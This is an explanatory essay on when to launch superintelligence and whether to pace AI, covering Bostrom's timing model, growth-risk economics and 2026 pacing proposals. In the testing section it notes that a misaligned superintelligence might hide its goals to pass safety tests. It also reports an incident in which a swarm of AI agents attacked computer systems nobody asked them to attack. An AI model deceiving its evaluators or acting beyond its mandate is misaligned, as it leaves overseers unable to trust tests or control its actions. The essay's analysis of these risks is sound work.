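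The length of the pause is also nearly an assumption. In his tables, the best pause is very often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are exactly the points where he assumes safety progress slows down. If the burst of safety progress lasted five years instead of a few months, the best pause would often last about five years. His reasons for expecting a burst are plausible, but its length is a guess because nobody has yet had an AGI to study.

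Ordinary mortality could also change while people wait. Suppose AGI already exists, the risk of launching it starts at 80%, and progress in the later years of the pause is 5% a year. Bostrom's best pause is 6.3 years. If mortality doubled during the pause, perhaps because early AI systems had made the world more dangerous, the best pause would be 2.6 years. If other medical advances cut mortality to the level he expects after a successful launch, it would be 18 years, or 34 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. Merely expecting such advances could justify waiting. If the rate of age-related decline were sure to fall by 90% within five years, most people could expect to survive a 50-year delay, and about as many people would die during it as during a ten-year delay now.

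One reader complained that Bostrom estimates almost everything except the chance of effective anti-aging medicine in the next few decades without superintelligence. For a 30-year-old, that chance could matter more than anything in the tables. Bostrom replied that progress on aging has been slow, but gave no probability. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early. Others suggested preserving people's bodies at very low temperatures until medicine could revive them. Bostrom thought the technique might already work, but observed that hardly anybody had signed up for it in decades.

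### Launching when the tests look good enough

People probably won't know how dangerous the system is, and without that knowledge a fixed launch date doesn't make sense. In Bostrom's most elaborate model, the starting risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work cuts the risk by another 20%. A system with risk *r* fails the test with probability *r*, and people revise their estimate of the risk after each result.

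If AGI already exists, the average starting risk is 50%, and safety work lowers it to 40% by the first test. The estimate then drops to about 24% if the system passes or rises to about 64% if it fails. A single result is weak evidence, and Bostrom notes that such tests can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are better at exposing extremely dangerous systems.

With testing, the best launch date depends on the results, so two systems that look identical at the start may launch years apart. If AGI is already available and safety progress is slow later in the pause, Bostrom finds that a system with a true starting risk of 1% would launch after an average of 1.4 years, and one with a risk of 99% after 8.9 years. Without tests, people would launch both after 3.9 years. Testing lengthens the average wait to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later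 safety progress is faster, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk. Testing makes people better off in every scenario he tries, by at most 4%.

These gains depend on dangerous systems tending to fail the tests. The mathematician Olle Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or abilities, and he sees early signs of such awareness in existing systems. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing, a pass would be worth much less than in the model and might be misleading. The tests also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure, as Bostrom acknowledges.

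### Who gains from haste?

The best time to launch superintelligence differs among people alive today, and those with few years left lose most by waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula without discounting implies that someone who can expect to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months. The wait rises to 9.4 years for someone with 40 years left and 12.7 years for someone with 60. Sick people are in much the same position as the old. People who are poor or miserable have another reason to hurry, because they have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

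Many moral philosophers and economists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody who is badly off. This is called prioritarianism, and Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that poorer people still have fewer years left on average because their lives are shorter.

It is harder to decide whether the old are worse off than the young, because they have fewer years left but have already lived more. Bostrom rejects counting the years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. Total lifespan seems to Bostrom a better measure. In rich countries it also tends to count the old as worse off, since younger people can expect to benefit from decades of further medical progress.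 In poor countries the answer is unclear, because many children die very young.

What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view of lifespan would favour a considerably later launch. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. Superintelligence would then have less to offer, and the young would have most to lose from a failed launch, because they haven't yet had their 70 years. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that old people value the time they have left, but not that people would value their ninth century as much as their first.

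The case for hurrying on behalf of the poor and sick also depends on their sharing in the benefits. Every survivor in the model gets the same long life. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country that leads in AI might gain more than others, but he leaves that question aside. If the new medicine took decades to reach the poorest countries, their people would bear the full risk of an early launch and receive much less of the benefit.

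One reader worried that the launch would never come, because each year the people then alive would calculate that they should wait a few more years. This doesn't happen in the basic model, because the threshold P\* stays the same while the risk falls towards it, so the remaining wait gets shorter every year. But Bostrom sees a similar danger in practice, because the people who decide may always be healthy and middle-aged. By the time one group is old enough to want a launch, it may have been replaced by another that would rather wait.

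### Do people alive today care only about people alive today?

Most objections to the paper concern its choice to consider only people alive today. Critics said that once Bostrom had set future generations aside, his answer was bound to be a gamble on long life for the present one. Haggstrom finds the choice especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the interests of the vast number of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

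Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it could be one part of a reasonable outlook. He said philosophers often work out what a single position implies before combining it with others, as he had done for the impersonal view in several earlier papers. This is a good defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't make the results a guide to policy, and he doesn't claim that it does.

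The same answer doesn't work against a second criticism, because this one accepts the person-affecting view. Besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, many people alive today want humanity to continue, and a view that counts their interests could count that wish too. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones, and often leave future ones with large debts, so a view that ignores future people is closer to how societies make decisions than one that counts them equally. His critic agreed that few people care about present and future people equally, but said that this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

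The critic is right, and caring even a little about the future changes the answer a lot. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model without discounting is after eight months, which gives the average person another 1,121 years of expected life. One reader suggested asking how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. They could wait almost 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.4% and still leave them an average of more than 1,000 years.

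Life expectancy hardly changes around the date that maximizes it. Waiting five years instead of eight months reduces it by only about 2% but lowers the risk of extinction by nearly seven percentage points. Anyone who puts even a small value on humanity's survival would think the longer wait worthwhile.

### Their children, and their consent

Parents' wishes for their children raise a similar problem. Bostrom considers such wishes. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait for a safer system, but they might prefer an earlier one for her sake. He expects the two effects roughly to cancel out. Häggström objects that this applies only to people alive now, so his own concern for later generations doesn't count. Bostrom's argument seems sound for living relatives. But if a couple hope to have children in ten years, those children don't yet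 exist to want an earlier launch for the couple's sake, so nothing cancels out the couple's wish for a world in which to raise a family.

Haggstrom also doubts that people value long life as the model assumes. He predicts that the average person, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, and answers to such a strange question might not be very stable. Other readers argued more cautiously that few people seem to want extreme longevity, since societies devote so little effort to achieving it. But that may be because people have never believed it was possible.

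If people's real preferences are so uncertain, it seems natural to ask them. Bostrom draws a comparison with risky heart surgery, but a surgeon would need the patient's agreement. Critics complained that the paper leaves this decision to someone who calculates what would be best for everyone. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a permanent ban, which even he considers too much. He does think a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, and he is shocked that the paper doesn't mention consent.

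The paper comes closest to an answer when Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. That leaves room for requiring consent without arguing for or against it. A long delay could also be imposed on people who never agreed to it, including those who would die waiting, but a worldwide vote would give them a say too. The old, the sick and the young would want different things, and a vote seems a fairer way to settle that than averaging their life expectancies.

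### How people quote the paper

Some critics accepted that the paper was careful about its assumptions but expected others to use it carelessly. They accused Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when criticized. Here the bold claim would be that the world should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one that hurrying increases life expectancy under certain assumptions. Haggstrom says the thought of policymakers taking the paper literally gives him nightmares. He worries especially about Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who he thinks already has strong motives to press ahead.

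A critic said that the paper's main assumption should have been more prominent, and Bostrom asked how it could be more prominent than in the title, which refers to "existing people". The abstract also mentions the person-affecting stance, including where Marginal Revolution quoted it. Bostrom opened the version he posted online with a note that judging which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. The critic answered that "existing people" doesn't make clear that the paper leaves out what those people want for the future. The critic also pointed to unqualified sentences, such as the one in the conclusion that calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence.

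The critics were partly right about how the paper would be quoted. Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, covered it under a headline saying that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". The line below added that a pause might make sense at the very end but would be risky. Those two lines cover both halves of Bostrom's slogan but omit that the calculation counts only people who are alive now.

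## Does faster technological progress in general raise or lower total risk?

Bostrom measured the benefit of superintelligence mainly in years of life. Economists who study the same trade-off usually start with consumption (the goods and services people use) and ask how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on whether the world would be safe if technology stopped advancing.

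### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version 2024), Jones assumes that it is safe to stop using AI. In his example, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People choose how many years, T, to use it. If they survive, they stop, and their consumption stays permanently at the level it has reached.

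Let G be the growth rate, h the yearly risk, and u(c) the value of a year lived at consumption c, with death counting as zero. People then want to maximize

e^(−hT) · u(c₀e^(GT)).

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives

u(c)/(c · u′(c)) = G/h.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is roughly 6. The right side is 10%/1%, or 10. People should therefore use the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

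How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which Jones represents with γ. Bostrom's γ of 0.26 applied to years of life, so it isn't comparable. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, Jones's figures imply that u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A year of life is then worth 6 today and 6.5 if consumption doubles, but never more than 7, however rich people become.

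| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2%, G/h would be 5, which is already below 6, so people should stop at once in all three cases. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so the exact numbers matter little, but the answer can change sharply within the range of risks that experts consider possible.

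Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. With γ at 2 and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want to use the AI for about five years, accepting a total risk of 10%. The average American would not want to use it at all.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones puts all the risk at the moment people adopt AI and calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate may also halve.

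| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises the value of a year only from 6 to 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, people should accept at most a 1 in 7 risk for that gain. But ordinary growth would bring much of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

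Longer lives don't lose value in this way. In Jones's example, people discount the future by 1% a year, and the chance of dying adds another 1%. A constant benefit for life is therefore worth 50 times its yearly value (1/0.02). Halving the death rate raises this to about 67 times (1/0.015). Without any extra growth, the longer life justifies a risk of up to 25%. This is Bostrom's comparison of launching now with never launching, but with a smaller medical benefit and some discounting.

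Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because extinction would destroy so much. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%. That figure is so high partly because Jones assumes the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster. When he instead fixes the number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

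Like Bostrom's life-expectancy figures, these calculations treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that counting extinction as worse would lower the acceptable risks.

They also assume that refusing AI is safe. Suppose that without AI the world faced an extra 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and that AI would remove it. Only the total chance of dying matters in Jones's model, so removing this risk counts the same as curing a disease. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk from AI would then rise from 4.9% to 9.6%. If the extra risk were 1% a year, the acceptable risk from AI would be 38%.

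### When stopping is dangerous too

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) start from a world that already has risky technology and conclude that the speed of progress that minimizes total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that speed, faster progress makes people both richer and safer.

The central argument is short. Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the overall level of technology, A. The hazard might be high, for instance, at a level where people can engineer pathogens but can't yet detect them quickly. Let h(A) be the hazard at each level and g(A) the speed at which the world passes through it. Crossing a small stretch dA takes dA/g(A) years, so the cumulative hazard is

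H = ∫ h(A)/g(A) dA,

and the chance of surviving is e^(−H). Speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through any level lowers the total. If a dangerous stretch lasts 100 years and the hazard is 1% a year, H is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. If the world crosses the same stretch twice as fast, H is 0.5 and the chance is 61%.

This holds even if progress is currently making the world more dangerous. Suppose the dangerous stretch is 50 years away. Doubling the speed of progress would bring its start forward to year 25 and create a 22% chance of catastrophe by year 50, a risk nobody would face in that time at the normal speed. But it would also raise the chance of getting through the whole stretch from 37% to 61%.

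In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down. Bostrom's calculations, by contrast, favoured haste when they counted only present people, because in them progress lengthens those people's lives. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's analysis, progress brings present people only risk.

The speed-up also has to last to lower total risk. If people reach a dangerous level of technology ten years early but reach the next level on the original date, they spend ten extra years in danger. A burst of progress followed by a slowdown can therefore raise total risk.

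Stopping altogether is even worse in this model because, as in Binder's, catastrophe is eventually certain if the hazard never falls. In the previous version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might fall at first, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions they would presumably fail to survive one.

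Very slow progress can be as bad as none. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year today and is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows by 1% a year, the chance of surviving forever is 37%, and if it grows by 2% a year, the chance is 61%. But if technology rises each year by a fixed amount, equal to 1% of today's level, the risk falls so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain.

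A reader in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that stopping might still be better if risk is low now and a very high peak lies ahead. This is wrong if only surviving forever counts, because any constant hazard is eventually fatal, but people may reasonably also care about how long humanity lasts. A constant hazard of 0.01% a year gives humanity an average of 10,000 more years, while crossing a peak with a cumulative hazard of 3 gives it a 5% chance of reaching safety. Many people would prefer the 10,000 years, although someone who puts an astronomical value on the far future would not.

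### Why the danger might rise and then fall

In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that the danger might end as people get richer. They might now be advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

The 2024 model makes this precise. A is now the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, whether by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky products. The hazard rate is

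h = k · A^α · x^β,

where α is positive, β is greater than α, and β is also greater than 1. If people always gave up the same share for safety, technology would make the world steadily more dangerous.

While people are fairly poor, they value extra consumption highly and spend little on safety, so the hazard rises. As they get richer, they value additional consumption less and staying alive more, which is also why richer people refuse to gamble in Jones's model. Eventually they give up enough consumption for safety that the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution, which may rise as a country industrializes and fall once its people are rich enough to spend money on clean air.

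Faster growth helps by bringing forward the time when people are rich enough to pay for safety, and by making them more careful before then, because they have a better future to protect. In the model, this happens even if policymakers discount the future at an ordinary rate, so they don't need to care much about distant generations.

This result holds only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise, extra consumption keeps so much of its value that safety spending never lowers the hazard fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain.

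In the paper's example, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at just under 0.2% in about 25 years, and then declines. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, partly because the danger lasts so long. The hazard eventually falls by just 0.4% a year and takes about 170 years to halve, so most of the risk comes after the peak.

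Growth makes people safer in the model largely because it leads them to regulate dangerous technology more strictly. The result is therefore not an argument against regulation, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly say.

### When speed itself is dangerous

The argument so far has covered state risk but not step risk. If a risky experiment is equally dangerous whenever somebody does it, doing all the experiments twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. Jones's first model is of this kind, so the risk in it depends on how far people go before they stop, not on how fast they get there.

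But step risk may grow more than proportionally with speed, for example because people have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. There is then a best speed. Take the 100-year stretch again and let g now stand for the speed of progress as a multiple of today's. Crossing takes 100/g years, so a state hazard of 1% a year contributes 1/g to the cumulative hazard. Suppose the step hazard is 0.25% a year at today's speed and rises with the square of the speed. Over the crossing, it contributes 0.0025g² × 100/g, or g/4. The total is

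H(g) = 1/g + g/4.

The derivative, −1/g² + 1/4, is zero at g = 2.

| Speed | From state risk | From step risk | Total hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half today's | 2 | 0.125 | 2.125 | 12% |
| Today's | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 29% |
| Twice today's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 37% |
| Four times today's | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 29% |
| Eight times today's | 0.125 | 2 | 2.125 | 12% |

More generally, if the total hazard is a/g + bg, the best speed g is √(a/b). In the example, that is twice today's speed. If the step risk were four times as large, today's speed would be best, and if it were sixteen times as large, half today's speed would be best. Nobody has measured a/b for technology as a whole, so we can't use the model to determine whether the world is moving too fast or too slowly.

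As long as there is any state risk, the best speed is above zero, but it could still be a tenth of today's. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes a passage from the 2025 paper that makes the first point, and concludes that slowing down usually makes a catastrophe more likely, which doesn't follow.

Safety spending can make faster progress less dangerous. In the 2024 model, once people are already giving up some consumption for safety, a brief speed-up lowers total risk unless the step hazard rises very steeply with speed. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the hazard would have to rise faster than the fifth power of speed for the speed-up to increase total risk. This result relies on one safety measure covering any number of experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can do that, but protective equipment can't, since every laboratory needs its own. Trammell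 and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the effect.

### Is this a temporary time of perils?

The argument for speed depends on the danger eventually falling towards zero. The time of perils hypothesis is the idea that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period, after which it will be much safer. The astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous, and people who prioritize reducing existential risk often rely on it.

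Thorstad (2022) argues that the case for a "time of perils", in which existential risk is high now but will later fall sharply, is weak unless it appeals to AI. According to Harris's summary of a later paper, Thorstad thinks the best argument available is the Kuznets curve, on which risk rises and then falls as societies grow richer. But he objects that it links risk to consumption, whereas the worst dangers probably come from new technology. If so, a society that consumed less might not be much safer.

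This was a good objection to Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids it, because in that model the hazard rises with technology itself. But they still assume that people can always buy enough safety. Since β is greater than α, people who kept their consumption constant and spent all further gains on safety would face a falling hazard. This would be false if some future weapon had no adequate defence at any price. The only hope in the model would then be to give up nearly all consumption, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

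If the danger never falls, catastrophe comes eventually, and the speed of progress affects only when. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year now and will rise permanently to 1% once technology reaches a certain level. If the world gets there in 100 years, humanity lasts another 186 years on average. If it gets there in 50, the average falls to 144 years. If it stops before reaching that level, the average is 1,000 years. So people who doubt the time of perils hypothesis have a reason to favor slower progress.

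Thorstad makes an exception for AI, since a superintelligence that ended most other dangers might make the dangerous period temporary. But then the main reason to expect safety would be a successful launch, not a gradual increase in wealth, and the best overall speed of progress would depend mostly on how it affected that launch.

### Do safeguards keep up?

Faster progress lowers risk in the Kuznets model because policy responds to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policy doesn't respond. The hazard is A · x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as safeguards improve. Safeguards improve on a fixed timetable regardless of technology, so that x = 1/(1 + t)². If A grows as (1 + t)^k, where a larger k means faster progress, the cumulative hazard is 1/(1 − k) for k below 1. The chance of survival is 37% with no progress (k = 0), 14% at k = ½, and zero at k = 1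 or more.

Some safeguards probably don't develop faster when technology does. Negotiating a treaty or training inspectors takes years, and faster engineering doesn't necessarily shorten that. Other safeguards clearly respond to technology and wealth, since better technology helps produce vaccines and a growing economy can pay for regulation.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing down would lower total risk only if policy failed badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. That condition may not be hard to meet. A commenter on the first draft, in the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that governments may pay for dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that fear needn't fade as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that governments do far less about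 existential risk than even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the opposite extreme from good policy, a world run by advanced AI in which people make no effort to reduce the extinction hazard. In the model, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount to it every year, and faster growth adds more. Because the hazard never falls, faster growth cannot bring a safe period closer.

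Real policy lies somewhere between these cases. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that the data seem consistent with economic models in which societies give safety more priority as they get richer. This supports the direction of the Kuznets argument, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because people can learn from car crashes and polluted rivers but not from a catastrophe that kills everyone.

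### Why this isn't a case for speeding up AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about speeding up all technologies together. In the four-technology tree, doubling every speed shortened the exposure to D, but doubling the speed of D alone would have lengthened it. They accept that changing relative speeds may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of science as a whole.

Some readers have nevertheless applied the result directly to AI. The Faster, please! newsletter article *AI acceleration* argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty leaves less time exposed to the risks. It concludes that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." The argument holds only if each step is equally dangerous however soon people take it. If the steps are safer when researchers have had longer to study the previous system, the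 extra fifteen years could reduce the danger a great deal.

One reply is that speeding up AI comes close to speeding up everything, because AI can do research in almost every field. This is partly right, since AI might bring forward vaccines and better security along with new weapons. But it would not speed up everything equally. Clinical trials, elections and negotiations between governments would still take time, and these are some of the ways people turn new knowledge into protection.

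Gan separates three effects of slowing AI development, considering AI by itself. The world spends longer with AI systems at each level of ability, which adds state risk. The systems still pass through the same levels, so the slowdown itself doesn't change the step risk. Safety researchers also have more time to reduce both risks.

A related model, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), can be used to estimate how much safety research would have to achieve for a slowdown to reduce risk. At full speed, its scenario has a total hazard of 1.39, the same as Gan's, and half of this is state risk. Going at half speed would double the state risk and raise the total to 2.08. If the extra time produced no safety progress, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 87.5%. If it allowed researchers to halve the hazard throughout, the chance would fall to 65%. On these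 figures, slowing AI down reduces the risk only if the extra research removes more than a third of the half-speed hazard.

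## What could a pause or a speed limit on AI achieve?

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI. Pacing AI means controlling when it reaches each level of capability, either by pausing for a while or by slowing progress throughout. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four rules the government could impose.

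| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Companies can stockpile training data, and engineers can still make models more efficient |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak |
| Older models for AI research | Only models trained at least nine months ago may help | Auditors have to judge what counts as AI research |
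| Risk cap | Each company may create at most a 1% existential risk per month | Everything depends on the judgment of outside assessors |

Under the second rule, companies have to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it from research on making AI more capable. A company that did capability research under the name of safety would pay for all of it and then have to share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to the systems they build.

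The AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap if the government can carry it out well, because it slows companies only when they are doing something dangerous. The group admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk to allow. By comparison, American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per hour of flight. The group based the 1% figure on its guess that even with the cap, there would be a 40% chance of catastrophe.

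It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so the United States could slow down alone for about that long. An international agreement could last much longer. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's more ambitious plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Amodei's proposals, and the law

In September the head of Anthropic also called for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on safety research. His new reasons for concern were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that summer which nobody had asked them to attack.

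Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying these dangers in them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models have these abilities, and researchers can learn a great deal from them.

His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits. One possible limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals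 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

Suppose a company trains a leading model every three months and can't begin the next one until the waiting period ends. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 15%, and a 90-day wait would double it. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes making restrictions conditional. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move resources into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely.

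*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December 2026.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), they define it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or is capable enough to dominate humans. The first part of this definition also covers AGI, so the ban would apply before AI surpasses humans. President Trump has dismissed the calls for a slowdown.

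### Can a government limit both the risk and the delay?

The AI Futures Project wants to keep the monthly risk low and the United States ahead of China. These aims conflict if making AI safe takes longer than the American lead allows. Gan calculates when a government could promise both, in the same 2026 paper that gave the value of a month's pause.

In Gan's model of a company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, the safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. If F is the level of capability, the monthly hazard is

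[h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S),

where h(F) is the state hazard from using a model at that level and k(F) is the step hazard from each unit of further progress. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves both hazards.

The first promise caps this hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The second sets a deadline, so that AI must reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Going from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed, so under the deadline it can take up to 30 months.

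Without any safety knowledge, the final model would create a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to get it under the ceiling (2^5.8 ≈ 57).

Gan assumes that a company normally uses 5% of its computing power for safety, which removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month. If it used all its computing power for safety, it would have 20 times as much for that work but learn only 2.74 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. At that speed, halving the later hazard takes 2.9 months each time, so the company needs at least 17.2 months.

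This fits into 30 months. But if safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no company can keep both promises, however it arranges the work. The true minimum is higher than 57%, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the AI.

These numbers depend on judgments such as the 75% risk at full speed, which is the AI Futures Project's guess. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10%, and the ceiling and the productivity of research stayed the same, the final hazard would be only about four times the ceiling. It would then need to halve a little more than twice, which would take about six months. Gan avoids this change by lowering the ceiling in proportion to the risk, but a government with a ceiling fixed in law would find it much easier to meet if the risk were lower.

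### Learning first and developing later

Gan's way of keeping both promises is called learn-then-replay. For a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and makes no progress on capabilities. It then develops AI along exactly the path it would have followed at full speed, but a year later.

This works because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's scenario it doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. At full speed, half its computing power would have gone to capability research. A year later, one eighth provides the same amount, and the other seven eighths can go to safety.

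Even if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay lowers that to 2%. It keeps both promises as long as research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes, and at 69% the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Between 57% and 69%, it is unclear whether any plan would work.

In exchange for this safety, customers get no service for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13% of the value of five years of service. The percentage is fairly small only because AI is far more useful, and computing power far more plentiful, in the later years. Customers lose all the value of the first two years, and it's hard to see how a company could survive that long without revenue unless a government supported it.

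Better evidence would greatly reduce the loss from the plan. If regulators could rule out productivity lower than Gan assumes, the company could limit its safety-only period to 7.5 months and then give 39% of its computing power to customers. The loss would fall to 4.1% over five years, though it would still be about half over two years. The risk would be 8%.

The plan also depends on whether lessons from early models apply to later ones. If half that knowledge became useless by the time AI reached the final level, a year of learning would not be enough at Gan's assumed productivity.

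A company could also obey the ceiling and still be very dangerous. If the hazard stayed just below 0.0492 for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. Learn-then-replay is much safer because its hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

### When the extra time teaches nobody anything

Slowing down adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, as Gan's breakdown showed. A slower path is therefore more dangerous unless the extra time produces safety knowledge.

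Gan gives figures for two of the AI Futures Project's rules. If safety research achieves nothing, compute floors that stretch the 18 months to 30 raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies use older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. That rule would have to require models 21 months old to cause a year's delay, so on these figures a 14-day waiting period would change very little, for better or worse.

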